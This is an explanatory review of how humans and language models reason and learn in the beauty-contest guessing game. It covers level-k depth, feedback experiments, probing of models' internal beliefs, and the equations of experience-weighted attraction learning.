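GPT-5's guess against humans classifies it as a level-2 player, while its guesses against AI match the equilibrium of 0. The guess against humans would have come close to the first-round target in Nagel's sessions, and 0 would not have, so the higher guess doesn't indicate weaker reasoning. Kim interprets the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but a model would also guess lower against AI if it merely expected AI players to be more rational than people.

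With two players, expectations about the opponent shouldn't matter, because 0 is weakly dominant, meaning that no other number ever does better. Alekseenko and colleagues nevertheless found that the five models' average guesses ranged from 18.7 to 26.0 against an economics student and from 0.9 to 19.5 against someone from an economics or psychology conference. A player who recognised that 0 is dominant would have guessed it both times. People often miss this too. In the human experiment they replicated, only 10% of students and 37% of conference attendees chose 0.

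By contrast, o1 in Kader and Lee's study chose 0 almost every time in the two-player game. A player who sees that the lower number always wins can choose 0 right away, so o1's τ of 7.09 in that game is not evidence of seven steps of reasoning about the opponent.

Researchers can also tell the model how deeply its opponents reason, so that it doesn't have to guess. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* with four 2026 models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They used modified or new games instead of the beauty contest to reduce the risk that models would recall the answers. In one game, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20, with a bonus for being exactly 3 below one neighbour or 7 above the other. The best choices at successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and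 15, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 goes wrong at the fifth.

The correct depth ranged from 1 to 10. Three of the models chose the correct number in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, but it was within one level in at least 91%. Its errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, usually one too few, rather than from mistakes within a step.

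If one of these models guessed 22 in a beauty contest, it probably wouldn't be because it couldn't take a third step. However, Zhang and Sarkar's prompts describe the opponent's depth, and they state the level directly for opponents above level 4. The results therefore show that the models can carry out a long chain of reasoning when they know how long it should be, but not how many steps they take when they have to judge the length themselves.

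### Reading the reasoning behind the number

A player who expects beginners to average 75 and takes two steps guesses 33.3, the same as a player who starts from 50 and takes one step. Researchers can distinguish the two by having players write down their reasoning and then coding it by level.

Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this with 72 students in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning*, using a method that Burchardi and Penczynski introduced in 2014. The students play in pairs. Each suggests a number to their partner and sends one message to justify it. Both then make a final choice, and a computer picks one of the two as the team's guess. The message is a player's only chance to persuade their partner, which gives them a reason to explain their thinking. Players write it before seeing their partner's message, so it reflects their own reasoning.

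Two coders first read the messages without seeing the suggested numbers. They record the lowest level that each message clearly shows and the average that the writer expects from non-strategic players. A writer who only names a favourite number is at level 0. A writer who predicts the others' average and multiplies it by p is at level 1, and one who also expects the others to do this is at level 2. The coders then see the suggested number and record the highest level that fits both the number and the message. They work separately before trying to settle disagreements, and leave an entry blank if the evidence is unclear.

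At p = 2/3, the lowest and highest levels matched for only 28 of the 72 students, and no message clearly showed more than level 2. Among the 35 students who gave a starting point, the average was 57.6, and only 13 started from exactly 50. Counting steps from 50 for every guess therefore gives the wrong number for many people.

The coded levels may also be more stable than the guesses. Wang and colleagues found essentially no correlation between students' numbers in the beauty contest and their choices in another game that tests depth. The coded levels had correlations of about 0.26 and 0.27, depending on whether they used the lowest or highest level, but neither was significant at the 5% threshold.

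Language models can explain every guess in writing. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all 4,000 explanations from their five models into six categories, and only 23 contained no strategic reasoning. For the two-player game, they also checked whether each explanation showed that 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. None of the 500 did, even though Llama 4 Maverick's average guess against a conference attendee was 0.9. A researcher who looked only at the guesses could easily have concluded that the model had found this dominant strategy.

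One of the GPT-4o mini answers that Wang and colleagues print shows how hard such explanations can be to code. In a two-player game, the model expects a guess of about 50, calculates 33, notes that the other player may think the same way, and chooses 22, but it never multiplies 33 by 2/3. Under their rules, a cautious coder might record 1 as the lowest level and 2 as the highest. The explanation also shows that the model treated its single opponent like a large group, which the number 22 alone would not show.

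GPT-4o's categories are too coarse to measure depth precisely, because two steps and five steps fall into the same one. GPT-4o also classified some of its own answers, and each explanation ended with the chosen number, which could have influenced the classification. Zhang and Sarkar used a stricter procedure. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted from the model's reasoning what the model expected its opponent to choose. The judge did not see the model's own choice, the correct level or the description of the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar then calculated one depth from the stated expectation and another from the model's own choice.

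The depth coded from a model's explanation closely matched the depth coded from its number when the prompt described the opponent's level. The two sometimes differed when the model had to infer that level from 30 past choices. Against a non-strategic opponent, the models identified the opponent correctly in their reasoning but chose a number several levels too deep. Agreement between the two depths does not prove that the written reasoning produced the choice, since earlier studies that Zhang and Sarkar cite found models explaining answers they had already settled on. Coding the explanation and the number separately does reveal the cases in which they conflict.

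## What do language models do over repeated rounds?

When language models see the results of earlier rounds, their guesses usually move toward equilibrium, as people's do. The exceptions are mostly small or old models. It is harder to tell whether the models also reason further as the game goes on, because most researchers report how close the guesses came to equilibrium and few report how far the average guess moved from one round to the next.

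### Ten rounds in groups of copies

Kader and Lee ran their ten-round games at p = 2/3 and p = 4/3, with eleven copies of one model in each group. At p = 2/3, o1 opened at about level 2, and most of the other five models opened at level 0 or 1. By round 10, all the models were guessing close to 0 except Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was still near the level-3 guess of 14.8. The reasoning models approached 0 sooner than the standard models, and o1 was the fastest.

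A model that opens at level 0 or 1 and ends at level 3 has moved two or three steps over nine rounds of feedback, or 0.2 to 0.3 steps per round. Gemini's final guesses therefore don't show three steps of reasoning. The models that came close to 0 may not have reasoned deeply either, because a group that opens at 50 and takes one step per round from the previous average reaches 1.3 in round 10.

At p = 4/3, the five models other than o1 opened at level 0. Every model's guesses then rose, and all but Gemini 1.5 reached 100, so a shallow first guess didn't stop the models from adjusting later. Kader and Lee say the models seemed to reach 100 faster than people had in earlier experiments. Reaching 100 takes little reasoning, though, because a group that starts at 50 and applies one step of reasoning per round hits the cap of 100 by round 4.

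### A good start or a fast pace

A model can reach equilibrium early because it adjusts quickly or because it starts close to it. Suppose two groups both take one step per round at p = 2/3. The group that opens at 50 first averages less than 5 in round 7, while the group that opens at 22.2 does so in round 5 only because it started closer to equilibrium.

Part of o1's lead must come from this head start. Kader and Lee credit o1 with the best opening and the fastest convergence, but they present the round averages only in a graph and do not count steps from the previous average. It is therefore unclear how much faster o1 converges than the other models.

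*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines initial reasoning depth and learning in one score. Its benchmark, γ-Bench, includes a guessing game with p = 2/3 in which ten copies of a model play 20 rounds. The score is 100 minus the average guess across all rounds. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both scored 94.3, which means an average guess of 5.7. Several combinations of opening guess and learning speed would produce that average.

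| Opening guess | Steps per round that give an average of 5.7 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 |
| 33.3 | 0.9 |
| 22.2 | 0.5 |

Two models with the same score could therefore differ almost threefold in how fast they adjust. The scores still allow a rough check on depth. A group that opened at 50 and took exactly one step every round would score 92.5, and only four of the 13 models scored higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest score, 95.4.

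For GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues also describe the individual rounds. Its copies started at or near 50 and then drifted down, and their guesses depended mainly on the previous round's result. The average over all 20 rounds was 34.6, which implies only 0.1 steps per round if the copies moved from 50 at a constant pace.

Huang and colleagues consider this average close to human behaviour because Nagel's players averaged 36.7, but that figure covers only the first round, before any feedback. By round 3, the averages in her p = 2/3 sessions had fallen to between 10 and 20.2. GPT-3.5 started higher than those players and adjusted far more slowly.

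Huang and colleagues also changed the multiplier. GPT-3.5 averaged 74.9 at p = 4/3, so its guesses moved in the right direction. But Huang and colleagues report the same average, 34.59, for p = 1/2 and p = 2/3. With the same opening and the same number of steps per round as at p = 2/3, the average at p = 1/2 would have been about 27.5. The matching figures may be a reporting error. If they are correct, GPT-3.5 was lowering its guesses without using the multiplier to decide how far.

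### Steps from the previous average

An experiment by Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, provides the averages needed for a direct count. Four sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, played against one another for five rounds. The multiplier was 1/2 and the range was 0 to 200, so a level-0 player would guess 100 on average. Before each guess, a model had to predict the next average and write down what every player wanted and would probably choose.

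| Round | Average guess | Steps from 100 | Steps from the previous average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.0 | −0.1 | – |
| 2 | 70.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The group appears to go from no reasoning to more than two steps when steps are counted from 100. But it never takes a full step from the previous round's average, and its depth by that measure rises once before falling back. Nagel's fourth session followed nearly the same path, with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 steps.

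The models' predictions help explain the slow pace. In rounds 4 and 5, the 1.5-billion model predicted no change from the previous round's average, giving 38.75 and 26.5. The 14-billion model also predicted too high an average in every round after the first. Natarajkumar and colleagues conclude that larger models tracked the average more accurately, but their table doesn't support a simple ranking by size. The 3-billion model's predictions were off by a mean of 14, the 14-billion model's by 19 and the 7-billion model's by 22. These figures appear to come from a single game, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

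Natarajkumar and colleagues also ran groups of four copies of the same model. The guesses of the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models stayed within a narrow range for all five rounds, while those of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models started lower and then fell. The larger models' guesses fell faster with the prompt that directs attention to the last target. The smaller models did better in the mixed group than among copies, but the mixed group also had the longer prompt, so either change could explain the difference.

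Lu (2024) did the same recount for models from several companies in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (published as *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*). Each group of nine different models played six rounds at p = 2/3, though one model, ChatGLM2, never produced usable answers. Lu repeated the game 30 times. The upper limit was a random number up to 1,000, so a model couldn't do well by recalling 33 or 22. Each prompt showed up to three past rounds, with every player's choice, the average, the target and the winner.

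The guesses of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and Claude 2 were all close to 0 by round 6. Each model's mean reasoning depth stayed between 0 and 1.4 steps, counted from the previous round's average, but Lu found that most models took slightly more steps as the game went on. GPT-4 started well below level 2, but many of its guesses in later rounds were about two steps deep.

This increase may have come from GPT-4 starting its reasoning from a different number rather than reasoning more deeply. Every model could see the previous target, which is already one step below the previous average, so starting from the target instead of the average would add a step. Despite its extra depth, GPT-4 earned less than GPT-3.5 in every round.

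Games against simple programs limit depth in another way. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play ten rounds at p = 0.8 against four programs that always repeated the last target. If that target was T, any guess between 0.41T and T would win. A player who took exactly one step from the previous average would also guess T, and nobody scores when all five players choose the same number.

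With a plain prompt, GPT-4 won only 1% of rounds. Its first guess was only 0.25 steps from 50, so it is unlikely to have guessed below 0.41T and must nearly always have guessed T or higher. That means it moved at most about one step per round, when slightly lower guesses would have beaten its opponents.

Zhang and colleagues then used a separate session to predict each opponent's next guess from its past choices, and gave those predictions to GPT-4 before it chose. With these predictions, GPT-4 won 75% of rounds. The model was the same, so the number of reasoning steps measured in each round describes the model together with its prompt. In games against other copies of GPT-4, the predictions also became more accurate over the rounds.

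### How copies change the game

Copies of a model that read nearly the same history tend to give nearly the same answer, so a model can predict the next average by working out its own guess. Extending the recent decline also works well, because few stray high numbers disturb the trend. In human groups, a player has to allow for people who reason differently, misunderstand the rules or try to spoil the game.

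Predictable opponents seem to help. In Zhang and colleagues' game, GPT-4 with its plain prompt won 65% of rounds when four programs always guessed 40, but 44% when their guesses varied around 40. Some of that drop is bad luck, since four scattered guesses are more likely to include one close to the target. Even so, a smooth decline among eleven copies is weaker evidence of skill at predicting others than the same decline in a mixed group.

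Identical guesses also change what a model can learn from the feedback. If ten copies all guess 50 at p = 2/3, the target is 33.3 and every copy is equally close to it. Under Lu's rules they would all share the prize, so a model that considers only whether it won has no reason to change its guess.

In γ-Bench, GPT-3.5 averaged 52 over the 20 rounds at temperature 0, where a model's answers vary least, compared with 34.6 at temperature 1. This may be because copies that nearly always agree would nearly always tie for the win. Huang and colleagues report the difference but don't test this explanation.

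Lu's experiments with group composition support the same conclusion. Ten copies of PaLM, an older Google model, stayed near 50 for all five rounds. When Lu replaced even one of them with GPT-3.5, the guesses fell, and they fell faster with more copies of GPT-3.5 in the group. Lu concludes that mixed groups speed up learning for both models.

PaLM often said that it was copying the previous winner, which suggests how this could happen without any deeper reasoning. In a group of five PaLM and five GPT-3.5 players, PaLM opened at 50 and GPT-3.5 at 66.7. The average was 58.3 and the target 38.9, so PaLM won the round. If GPT-3.5 then guesses the last target and PaLM repeats its winning 50, the new target is 29.6 and GPT-3.5 wins with 38.9, which gives PaLM a lower number to copy. In a group of ten PaLM players, the winning number would have stayed at 50.

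Lu also put the models in groups with programs that always guessed 0, and told the models that some opponents would do this. Both models generally moved to 0 faster when the programs made up more of the group. Five copies of GPT-3.5 facing five programs opened at about 66.6. In round 2, some of the copies guessed 22.209333, which is two thirds of the actual average, 33.314. The textbook level-2 guess would have been 22.222, so those copies must have calculated their answer from the feedback.

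They still earned nothing, because if five players guess x and five guess 0, the target is x/3, which is closer to 0 than to x. GPT-3.5 was taking one step from the last average without accounting for its own copies also lowering their guesses. PaLM sometimes jumped straight to 0 in round 2 when most of the group were programs, and Lu found that it earned as much as GPT-3.5 or more. So the model with greater initial depth did not adjust faster here.

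### Are language models static level-k players?

Teo argued in June 2026 that language models don't adjust in this way at all. According to Teo, training fixes a model's level for each kind of game, and the model doesn't revise its beliefs after seeing what others do in each round. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of size, temperature, numerical precision, instruction tuning and prompt wording.

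In Teo's beauty contest, larger models generally guessed lower, up to 14 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was an exception, and its guess rose from about 0.9 to 44.5 when Teo stored its weights more precisely. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That guess is 0.3 reasoning steps from 50, but it is also the upper limit after two rounds of eliminating impossible targets. These are all first guesses in a one-round game, so they can't show whether a model's reasoning level stays the same over repeated rounds.

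The evidence for static play comes from a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts in the common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains. The people in Teo's comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, while average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round for each of the six model sizes. No combination of settings matched the human decline. The 32-billion-parameter model also kept contributing in the final round at all but one temperature, even when told in the prompt that it was the last.

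Part of Teo's claim fits the beauty-contest results, since guesses can fall every round while a player's reasoning depth stays the same. In the mixed Qwen group, depth stayed below one step per round and showed no lasting increase. Most of Lu's models took more steps over time, but the increase was small.

The same results are harder to reconcile with the claim that models don't revise their beliefs, because at least some models do change what they expect from others in the beauty contest. GPT-3.5's guess of 22.209333 came from the average it had just seen, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model eventually updated its prediction to match each new average.

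Differences between models can't explain the whole contrast. In γ-Bench, ten copies of GPT-3.5 played both games for 20 rounds, and their guesses fell while their public contributions rose. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models also lowered their guesses in Natarajkumar and colleagues' groups of copies but didn't lower their contributions in Teo's game. The two experiments agree on the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, neither of which made much progress among its own copies. These small models are the best candidates for static players, though the two experiments also used different prompts and settings.

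The public goods game is a poor measure of reasoning depth. Contributing nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do, so a player can find that choice without reasoning about how the others reason. A model that keeps contributing may be giving weight to the group's payoff, or may have learned in training to cooperate. Teo found that instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, opened with higher contributions than the base models.

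A model whose contributions stay flat may still be responding to the other players. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model how much the others contributed on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them. People typically raise theirs by 0.5 to 0.7. Four copies of a model that all contribute about the same amount have little reason to change, whereas a human group often includes someone who contributes very little, and the others may then cut back. Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score in γ-Bench's public goods game means that it contributed nothing in any round. Its contributions couldn't decline, so the lack of a decline doesn't show that it failed to learn.

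The feedback also differs. A beauty-contest history usually includes the target, which shows how far a model's guess was from it and in which direction. Teo's models received their own history and the others' contributions, but would have had to calculate what a smaller contribution would have earned. A model could easily learn from the beauty-contest feedback and still fail to learn from the feedback Teo's models received.

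A direct test of the claim would be to run Teo's 360 combinations on a repeated beauty contest, counting steps from the previous round's average. Including stronger models would also help. Teo cites a separate benchmark in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round, and accepts that reasoning backward from a known final round may appear in models with more than 32 billion parameters. The newest model in any of the repeated beauty contests described here is Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, from 2025.

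## How can learning from feedback be told apart from repetition alone?

A player's guess can be lower in round 5 than in round 1 because the player has seen four sets of results or has had four more chances to think about the same problem. Researchers can only separate these causes by running the same game with and without showing players the results, then comparing how far the guesses fall.

Wang and colleagues had students play three beauty contests without feedback, but analysed only the first in case the students had learned something from repetition alone.

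### Three amounts of feedback

*Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (Grosskopf and Nagel, 2007) made this comparison in the two-player game with p = 2/3, where 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does.

In one experiment, 132 first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory played ten rounds in fixed pairs. After each round, 34 students saw their opponent's number, two thirds of the average and their own points. Another 46 saw only their points, from which they could tell whether they had won. The remaining 52 saw nothing until the end of the session. All the students wrote down a reason for each choice.

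In round 1, about 10% of the students chose 0 and 21% chose a number above 50. The three groups' first choices did not differ significantly, but their later choices did.

| | Opponent's number shown | Only points shown | Nothing shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who chose 0 in round 10 | 73.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Pairs with a significant downward trend | 13 of 17 | 5 of 23 | 2 of 26 |
| Losers who lowered their next number | 75.0% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
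| Winners above 0 who raised their next number | 22.1% | 45.9% | 49.6% |

Without feedback, choices did not trend downward overall, and one pair's choices rose significantly. Choices fell slowly in the group that saw only points, and by round 10 hardly more of these students chose 0 than in the group without feedback.

Half of the "losers" in the last column lowered their next number, even though they did not know they had lost. Random variation can produce this, since a lower number tends to follow an unusually high one. These students therefore provide the benchmark that Nagel's test of learning-direction theory lacked. Compared with them, students who knew only that they had lost were 3 percentage points more likely to lower their number, and students who also saw the opponent's number were 25 points more likely.

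Even with full feedback, the median took seven rounds to reach 0. After a loss, 39% of these students lowered their number but stayed above the winning number from that round, and only 15% went straight to 0. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that players reached equilibrium by adapting to the opponent's choices, not by working out the solution.

A choice of 0 in round 10 can come from either understanding or copying. In one pair, a student wrote in round 7 that the lower number always wins. The partner chose 0 in round 10 to see whether it would work for them too. Later choices also help to separate understanding from copying. Six students went straight to 0 after losing to a positive number, and all six stayed there. Eight students copied an opponent's winning 0, and three of them later moved away from it.

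Even in the group without feedback, a quarter of students chose 0 in round 10, compared with about a tenth of all students in round 1. A few probably found the answer by thinking again, while the others' choices changed in no common direction.

### Guesses that fell without feedback

Weber (2003), in *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, found the opposite in larger groups. His players made ten guesses and saw no results until they had finished. Their first guesses were similar to those in other beauty contests, but the average had fallen significantly by round 10. So some of the fall in an ordinary repeated game may come from repetition.

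Group size, the obvious difference between the two experiments, may not explain their different results. Grosskopf and Nagel's students later played four rounds in a larger group, and those without feedback did not lower their guesses then either. But four rounds is a short test, and the students had already played ten rounds of a different game.

The written reasons don't explain the difference either. Rick and Weber (2010), in *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback*, found that asking players to explain their choices has much the same effect as withholding feedback, and one can substitute for the other. Both seem to make people think harder about the game. Grosskopf and Nagel's students without feedback also gave written reasons, so if anything they should have learned more.

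The mix of players is a more promising explanation. In *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015) gave 60 students three minutes to guess two thirds of the average of the numbers eight other students had chosen a few days earlier. They could change their guess at any time, and their pay depended on the number they held at a randomly chosen second, so they had a reason to switch as soon as they changed their minds.

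The eight opponents had already chosen, so a player who lowered a guess could not have been expecting them to lower theirs. Weber's players could have expected this of each other, so their falling guesses don't prove that they came to understand the game better.

In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the students chose a number above 64 at some point after the first 40 seconds, although 64 would always do at least as well. These students averaged about 52 over the three minutes, and their guesses hardly fell. The other students' guesses fell by about eight points, based on the slope the researchers estimated. Part of that fall comes from how the researchers divided the students, since roughly a quarter of this second group had also chosen numbers above 64 early on and were placed in it only because they stopped.

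If thinking time helps only some people, guesses could fall in one sample but show no trend in another with many confused players. After ten rounds of practice, about 21% of Grosskopf and Nagel's students without feedback chose above 50 when they started the larger game. This matched the share among all the students in round 1, so many of the students without feedback had probably still not understood the game. Neither experiment measured understanding directly, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

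Rick and Weber's results also complicate the comparison between groups with and without feedback. If withholding feedback makes people think harder, the group without feedback doesn't show what the other group would have done without learning. Subtracting its fall in guesses from the fall in the group with feedback would understate how much the feedback contributed.

They also found that players who learned without feedback carried the reasoning over to new games with a similar structure, while players who had received feedback typically did not. A player who has only lowered their guesses to follow the falling average has little reasoning to carry over, so testing players on a new game can help show what they learned.

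### Removing the results from a language model's prompt

Most experiments with language models have included feedback but no comparison group without it. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which recreates published human experiments for AI agents, includes Nagel's repeated game with feedback after every round. The benchmark checks whether guesses converge in the right direction, which could happen through learning from feedback or through repetition alone.

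An experimenter can't simply copy Grosskopf and Nagel's design for a language model, which has no memory of earlier rounds outside its prompt. If the prompt leaves out everything about earlier rounds, the model's "second round" is just another first guess. The experimenter therefore has to decide what to include, and a fall in guesses would mean something different depending on what the prompt includes.

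| Left in the prompt, without results | What falling guesses would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance, since every round is a new first guess |
| The round number | The model associates later rounds with lower numbers, perhaps from its training text |
| The round number and the model's own guesses | It may also be continuing a falling series |
| The round number, its guesses and its reasoning | It may also be building on its earlier thinking |

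If guesses stay level over repeated rounds without results but fall when the prompt includes them, the model is learning from those results. If guesses fall just as far without results, the model isn't learning from feedback. A fall caused by the model's own earlier reasoning would still be in-context adaptation, but not learning from feedback.

The last version comes closest to the situation of Weber's players. The instructions would also need editing. Kader and Lee, for example, promise the average and the target after each round, and a model might react if it didn't receive them.

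No published beauty contest with language models appears to have removed the results in this way, so it is not known how much of the fall in the models' guesses would have happened without feedback.

### Records from other games and altered records

In a second test, a new player sees the record of a game that someone else played. Kocher, Sutter and Wakolbinger (2007) did this with people in *The Impact of Naïve Advice and Observational Learning in Beauty-contest Games*. Groups of three played four rounds at p = 2/3, and one member of each group saw the averages and targets from an earlier set of games before making a first guess. The averages were 32.9, 22.9, 20.5 and 12.3.

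Groups that included an informed player converged faster. Players who saw the record had only a temporary advantage, while those who received written advice from earlier participants did better than their uninformed opponents throughout. Kocher and colleagues used a simulation to show that the players who saw the record had not made full use of it.

Seeing the record can also make a player look like a deeper reasoner. If the two opponents average 32.9 in round 1, the guess that hits the target is 18.8. That guess is 2.4 steps from 50, but the player needed only one best reply to a number in the record to reach it.

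With a language model, a fresh copy has to receive the results of earlier rounds without the first copy's guesses and reasoning. If it received the first copy's exact prompt, the two would have the same weights and the same text, so their answers would differ only through random variation and the comparison would test nothing. Suppose the fresh copy is told that the last average was 20. If it guesses about 13, the results are enough to produce the lower guess. If it guesses 33, as it would with no record, the fall in the original game probably depended on the model's own earlier answers.

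The experimenter can also change the results reported to the model. Suppose the last average was 20 at p = 2/3, and the prompt gives it as 29 instead. A model that takes one step from the previous average should raise its guess by 6, from 13.3 to 19.3. One that takes two steps should raise it by 4, and one that copies the average should raise it by 9. A model that ignores the results won't change its guess. Altering the results could therefore show both whether a model uses them and how many steps it reasons from them.

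Changing the prompt is easy. The prompts printed in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* have separate slots for the history and the points. The experimenter would have to change both, because a new target can mean that a different player won. Small changes are safer than large ones, since a model might treat a record of rising averages at p = 2/3 as a mistake.

Neither test appears to have been run on language models in a beauty contest. The closest studies used other games. Teo's models responded to a stated average contribution, and Zhang and Sarkar's models inferred an opponent's reasoning depth from its past choices. These results show that models can use information about games they did not play, but they do not show that such information causes the usual fall in beauty-contest guesses.

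### Opponents whose guesses stay the same

Zhang and colleagues ran one of these tests in a beauty contest with p = 0.8, matching GPT-4 against four programs that always guessed 40. Any whole number from 17 to 39 would win every round. A player who reasons one step from the previous average, guessing 0.8 times that number, soon settles near 30 and keeps winning, but one who has only learned that guesses fall in this game will keep guessing lower and start to lose.

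GPT-4's 65% win rate with a plain prompt is hard to interpret. Its first guesses averaged about 47, so it probably lost most first rounds, but a model that learned from the first result would have won the other nine rounds. Zhang and colleagues report win rates but not the guesses in each round, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 stayed above 39 for too long or went below 17.

The results with other prompts are more informative. GPT-4 won 97% of rounds when it received predictions of its opponents' guesses before choosing, and 99% when another model first commented on its reasoning. To win that often, it must have guessed between 17 and 39 almost always. With the predictions, its first guess averaged 38.4 in the main experiment. If it had started there and multiplied its own last guess by 0.8 each round, it would have reached 15.7 by round 5 and begun to lose. With these prompts, at least, GPT-4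 was not just repeatedly lowering its guess toward 0.

Another of their prompts had GPT-4 summarise what it had learned after each round and carry the summary into the next. This raised its win rate from 65% to 81% against programs that always guessed 40, but left it at 1% against programs that repeated the last target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lessons from one round may not apply to the next when opponents keep changing.

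But writing a summary gives the model an extra task as well as extra text. A cleaner test would compare two runs that show the model the same past results, one with its earlier reasoning and one without. If the guesses were the same in both, the results alone would explain how the model adjusts. If the guesses fell more slowly without the reasoning, some of the fall in the other run would come from the model building on its earlier reasoning. No one appears to have run this test in a beauty contest either.

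### Reading the record without acting on it

If a model's guess stays the same after an experimenter alters the record, the model may not have registered the new average, or it may have registered it but failed to use it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found evidence of the second problem in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). They tested a poker variant, a word game with a hidden impostor, and repeated two-player, two-option games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, but not a beauty contest.

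Researchers trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict hidden facts about a game from the numbers inside a language model just before it chose. In the repeated games, one such fact was how often the opponent played each option. The researchers call a probe's prediction the model's internal belief. They also asked the models about these facts directly, and the answers were less accurate than the internal beliefs in four of five comparisons.

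In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to its own internal belief than it did with its actual choices. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Its internal beliefs contained enough information to close 96% of the remaining gap to perfect play.

Sobotka and colleagues then changed the models' internal beliefs directly to test whether their choices would follow. In the repeated games, the choices moved toward the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the beliefs into the prompt affected the models' choices more, but didn't consistently increase their earnings. Zhang and colleagues' predictions helped GPT-4 much more, perhaps because a player with a good prediction in a beauty contest has to do little more than one multiplication to choose a number.

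The models also became worse at updating their beliefs over time. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays A 40% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the first type should double. Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' updates with this ideal. By round 10 of the repeated games, the correlation for internal beliefs had fallen below half its starting value. Llama's updates were about the right size at first but became too small.

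If the same thing happens in beauty contests, a false average in round 9 may change a model's guess less than one in round 2. The position of the false result in the record could matter too. Sobotka and colleagues could recover the opponent's first and most recent choices from Llama's internal numbers in round 15 more easily than the choices in between. An experimenter who changes only a middle round could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't learn from results.

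Asking the model to predict the next average before it guesses would help show why its guess doesn't respond to an altered record. If the prediction follows the altered record but the guess does not, the model has read the record without acting on it. If neither changes, the cause is less clear, because a model's stated beliefs can be less accurate than its internal ones. Asking for a prediction may also change the guess, so some runs should omit the question.

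Sobotka and colleagues' main prompt for the repeated games told the models to answer with only a single letter. A reasoning model that writes out a prediction and then calculates its guess may be better at acting on what it has read.

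## How does experience-weighted attraction learning work in this game?

Withholding the results in a repeated game can show whether players learn from them, but not how players use one result to choose their next guess. Learning models give an explicit rule for that choice. In experience-weighted attraction learning (EWA), each number has a score, called its attraction. A number's attraction rises when the player wins with it and also, usually by less, when the player chose a different number but this one would have won. The player then picks a number at random, and numbers with higher attractions are more likely to be picked.

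The EWA model in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) combines two older kinds of model. In reinforcement learning, players repeat choices that have worked well. In belief learning, they use earlier rounds to predict what the others will do and respond to that prediction. Both are special cases of EWA, although researchers had often treated them as fundamentally different.

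### The equations

After round t, the learning model updates an experience weight N and the attraction A of each number j. It then uses the attractions to calculate the probability P of choosing each number in the next round.

N(t) = φ(1 − κ)N(t−1) + 1

Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t−1)Aⱼ(t−1) + wⱼ(t)πⱼ(t)] / N(t)

Pⱼ(t+1) = exp(λAⱼ(t)) / Σₖ exp(λAₖ(t))

πⱼ(t) is the payoff the player would have earned by choosing number j in round t, given the other players' guesses. The weight wⱼ(t) is 1 for the number the player chose and δ for every other number. Papers usually write this weight as δ + (1 − δ)I, where I is 1 for the chosen number and 0 for the rest.

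The notation follows Camerer, Ho and Chong in *Behavioural Game Theory*. An earlier version (1997) of the original article, *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, uses a single parameter ρ in place of φ(1 − κ).

The parameter δ is the weight a player puts on forgone payoffs, from 0 (ignoring what other numbers would have earned) to 1 (treating a missed win like a real one). Camerer and colleagues suggest that δ depends on how easily people imagine the alternatives and how reliable their information about those alternatives is.

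The parameter φ controls how much past experience counts. It can be below 1 because players forget, or because they deliberately discount old results when other players keep changing their choices. Players in a beauty contest have good reason to do this, since a number that won two rounds ago is usually too high now.

The parameter κ determines whether past payoffs are averaged or added up. At κ = 0, an attraction is a weighted average of past payoffs, so it can't exceed the prize unless its starting value did. At κ = 1, N equals 1 after every round and payoffs accumulate, so a few wins can keep a player choosing the same number.

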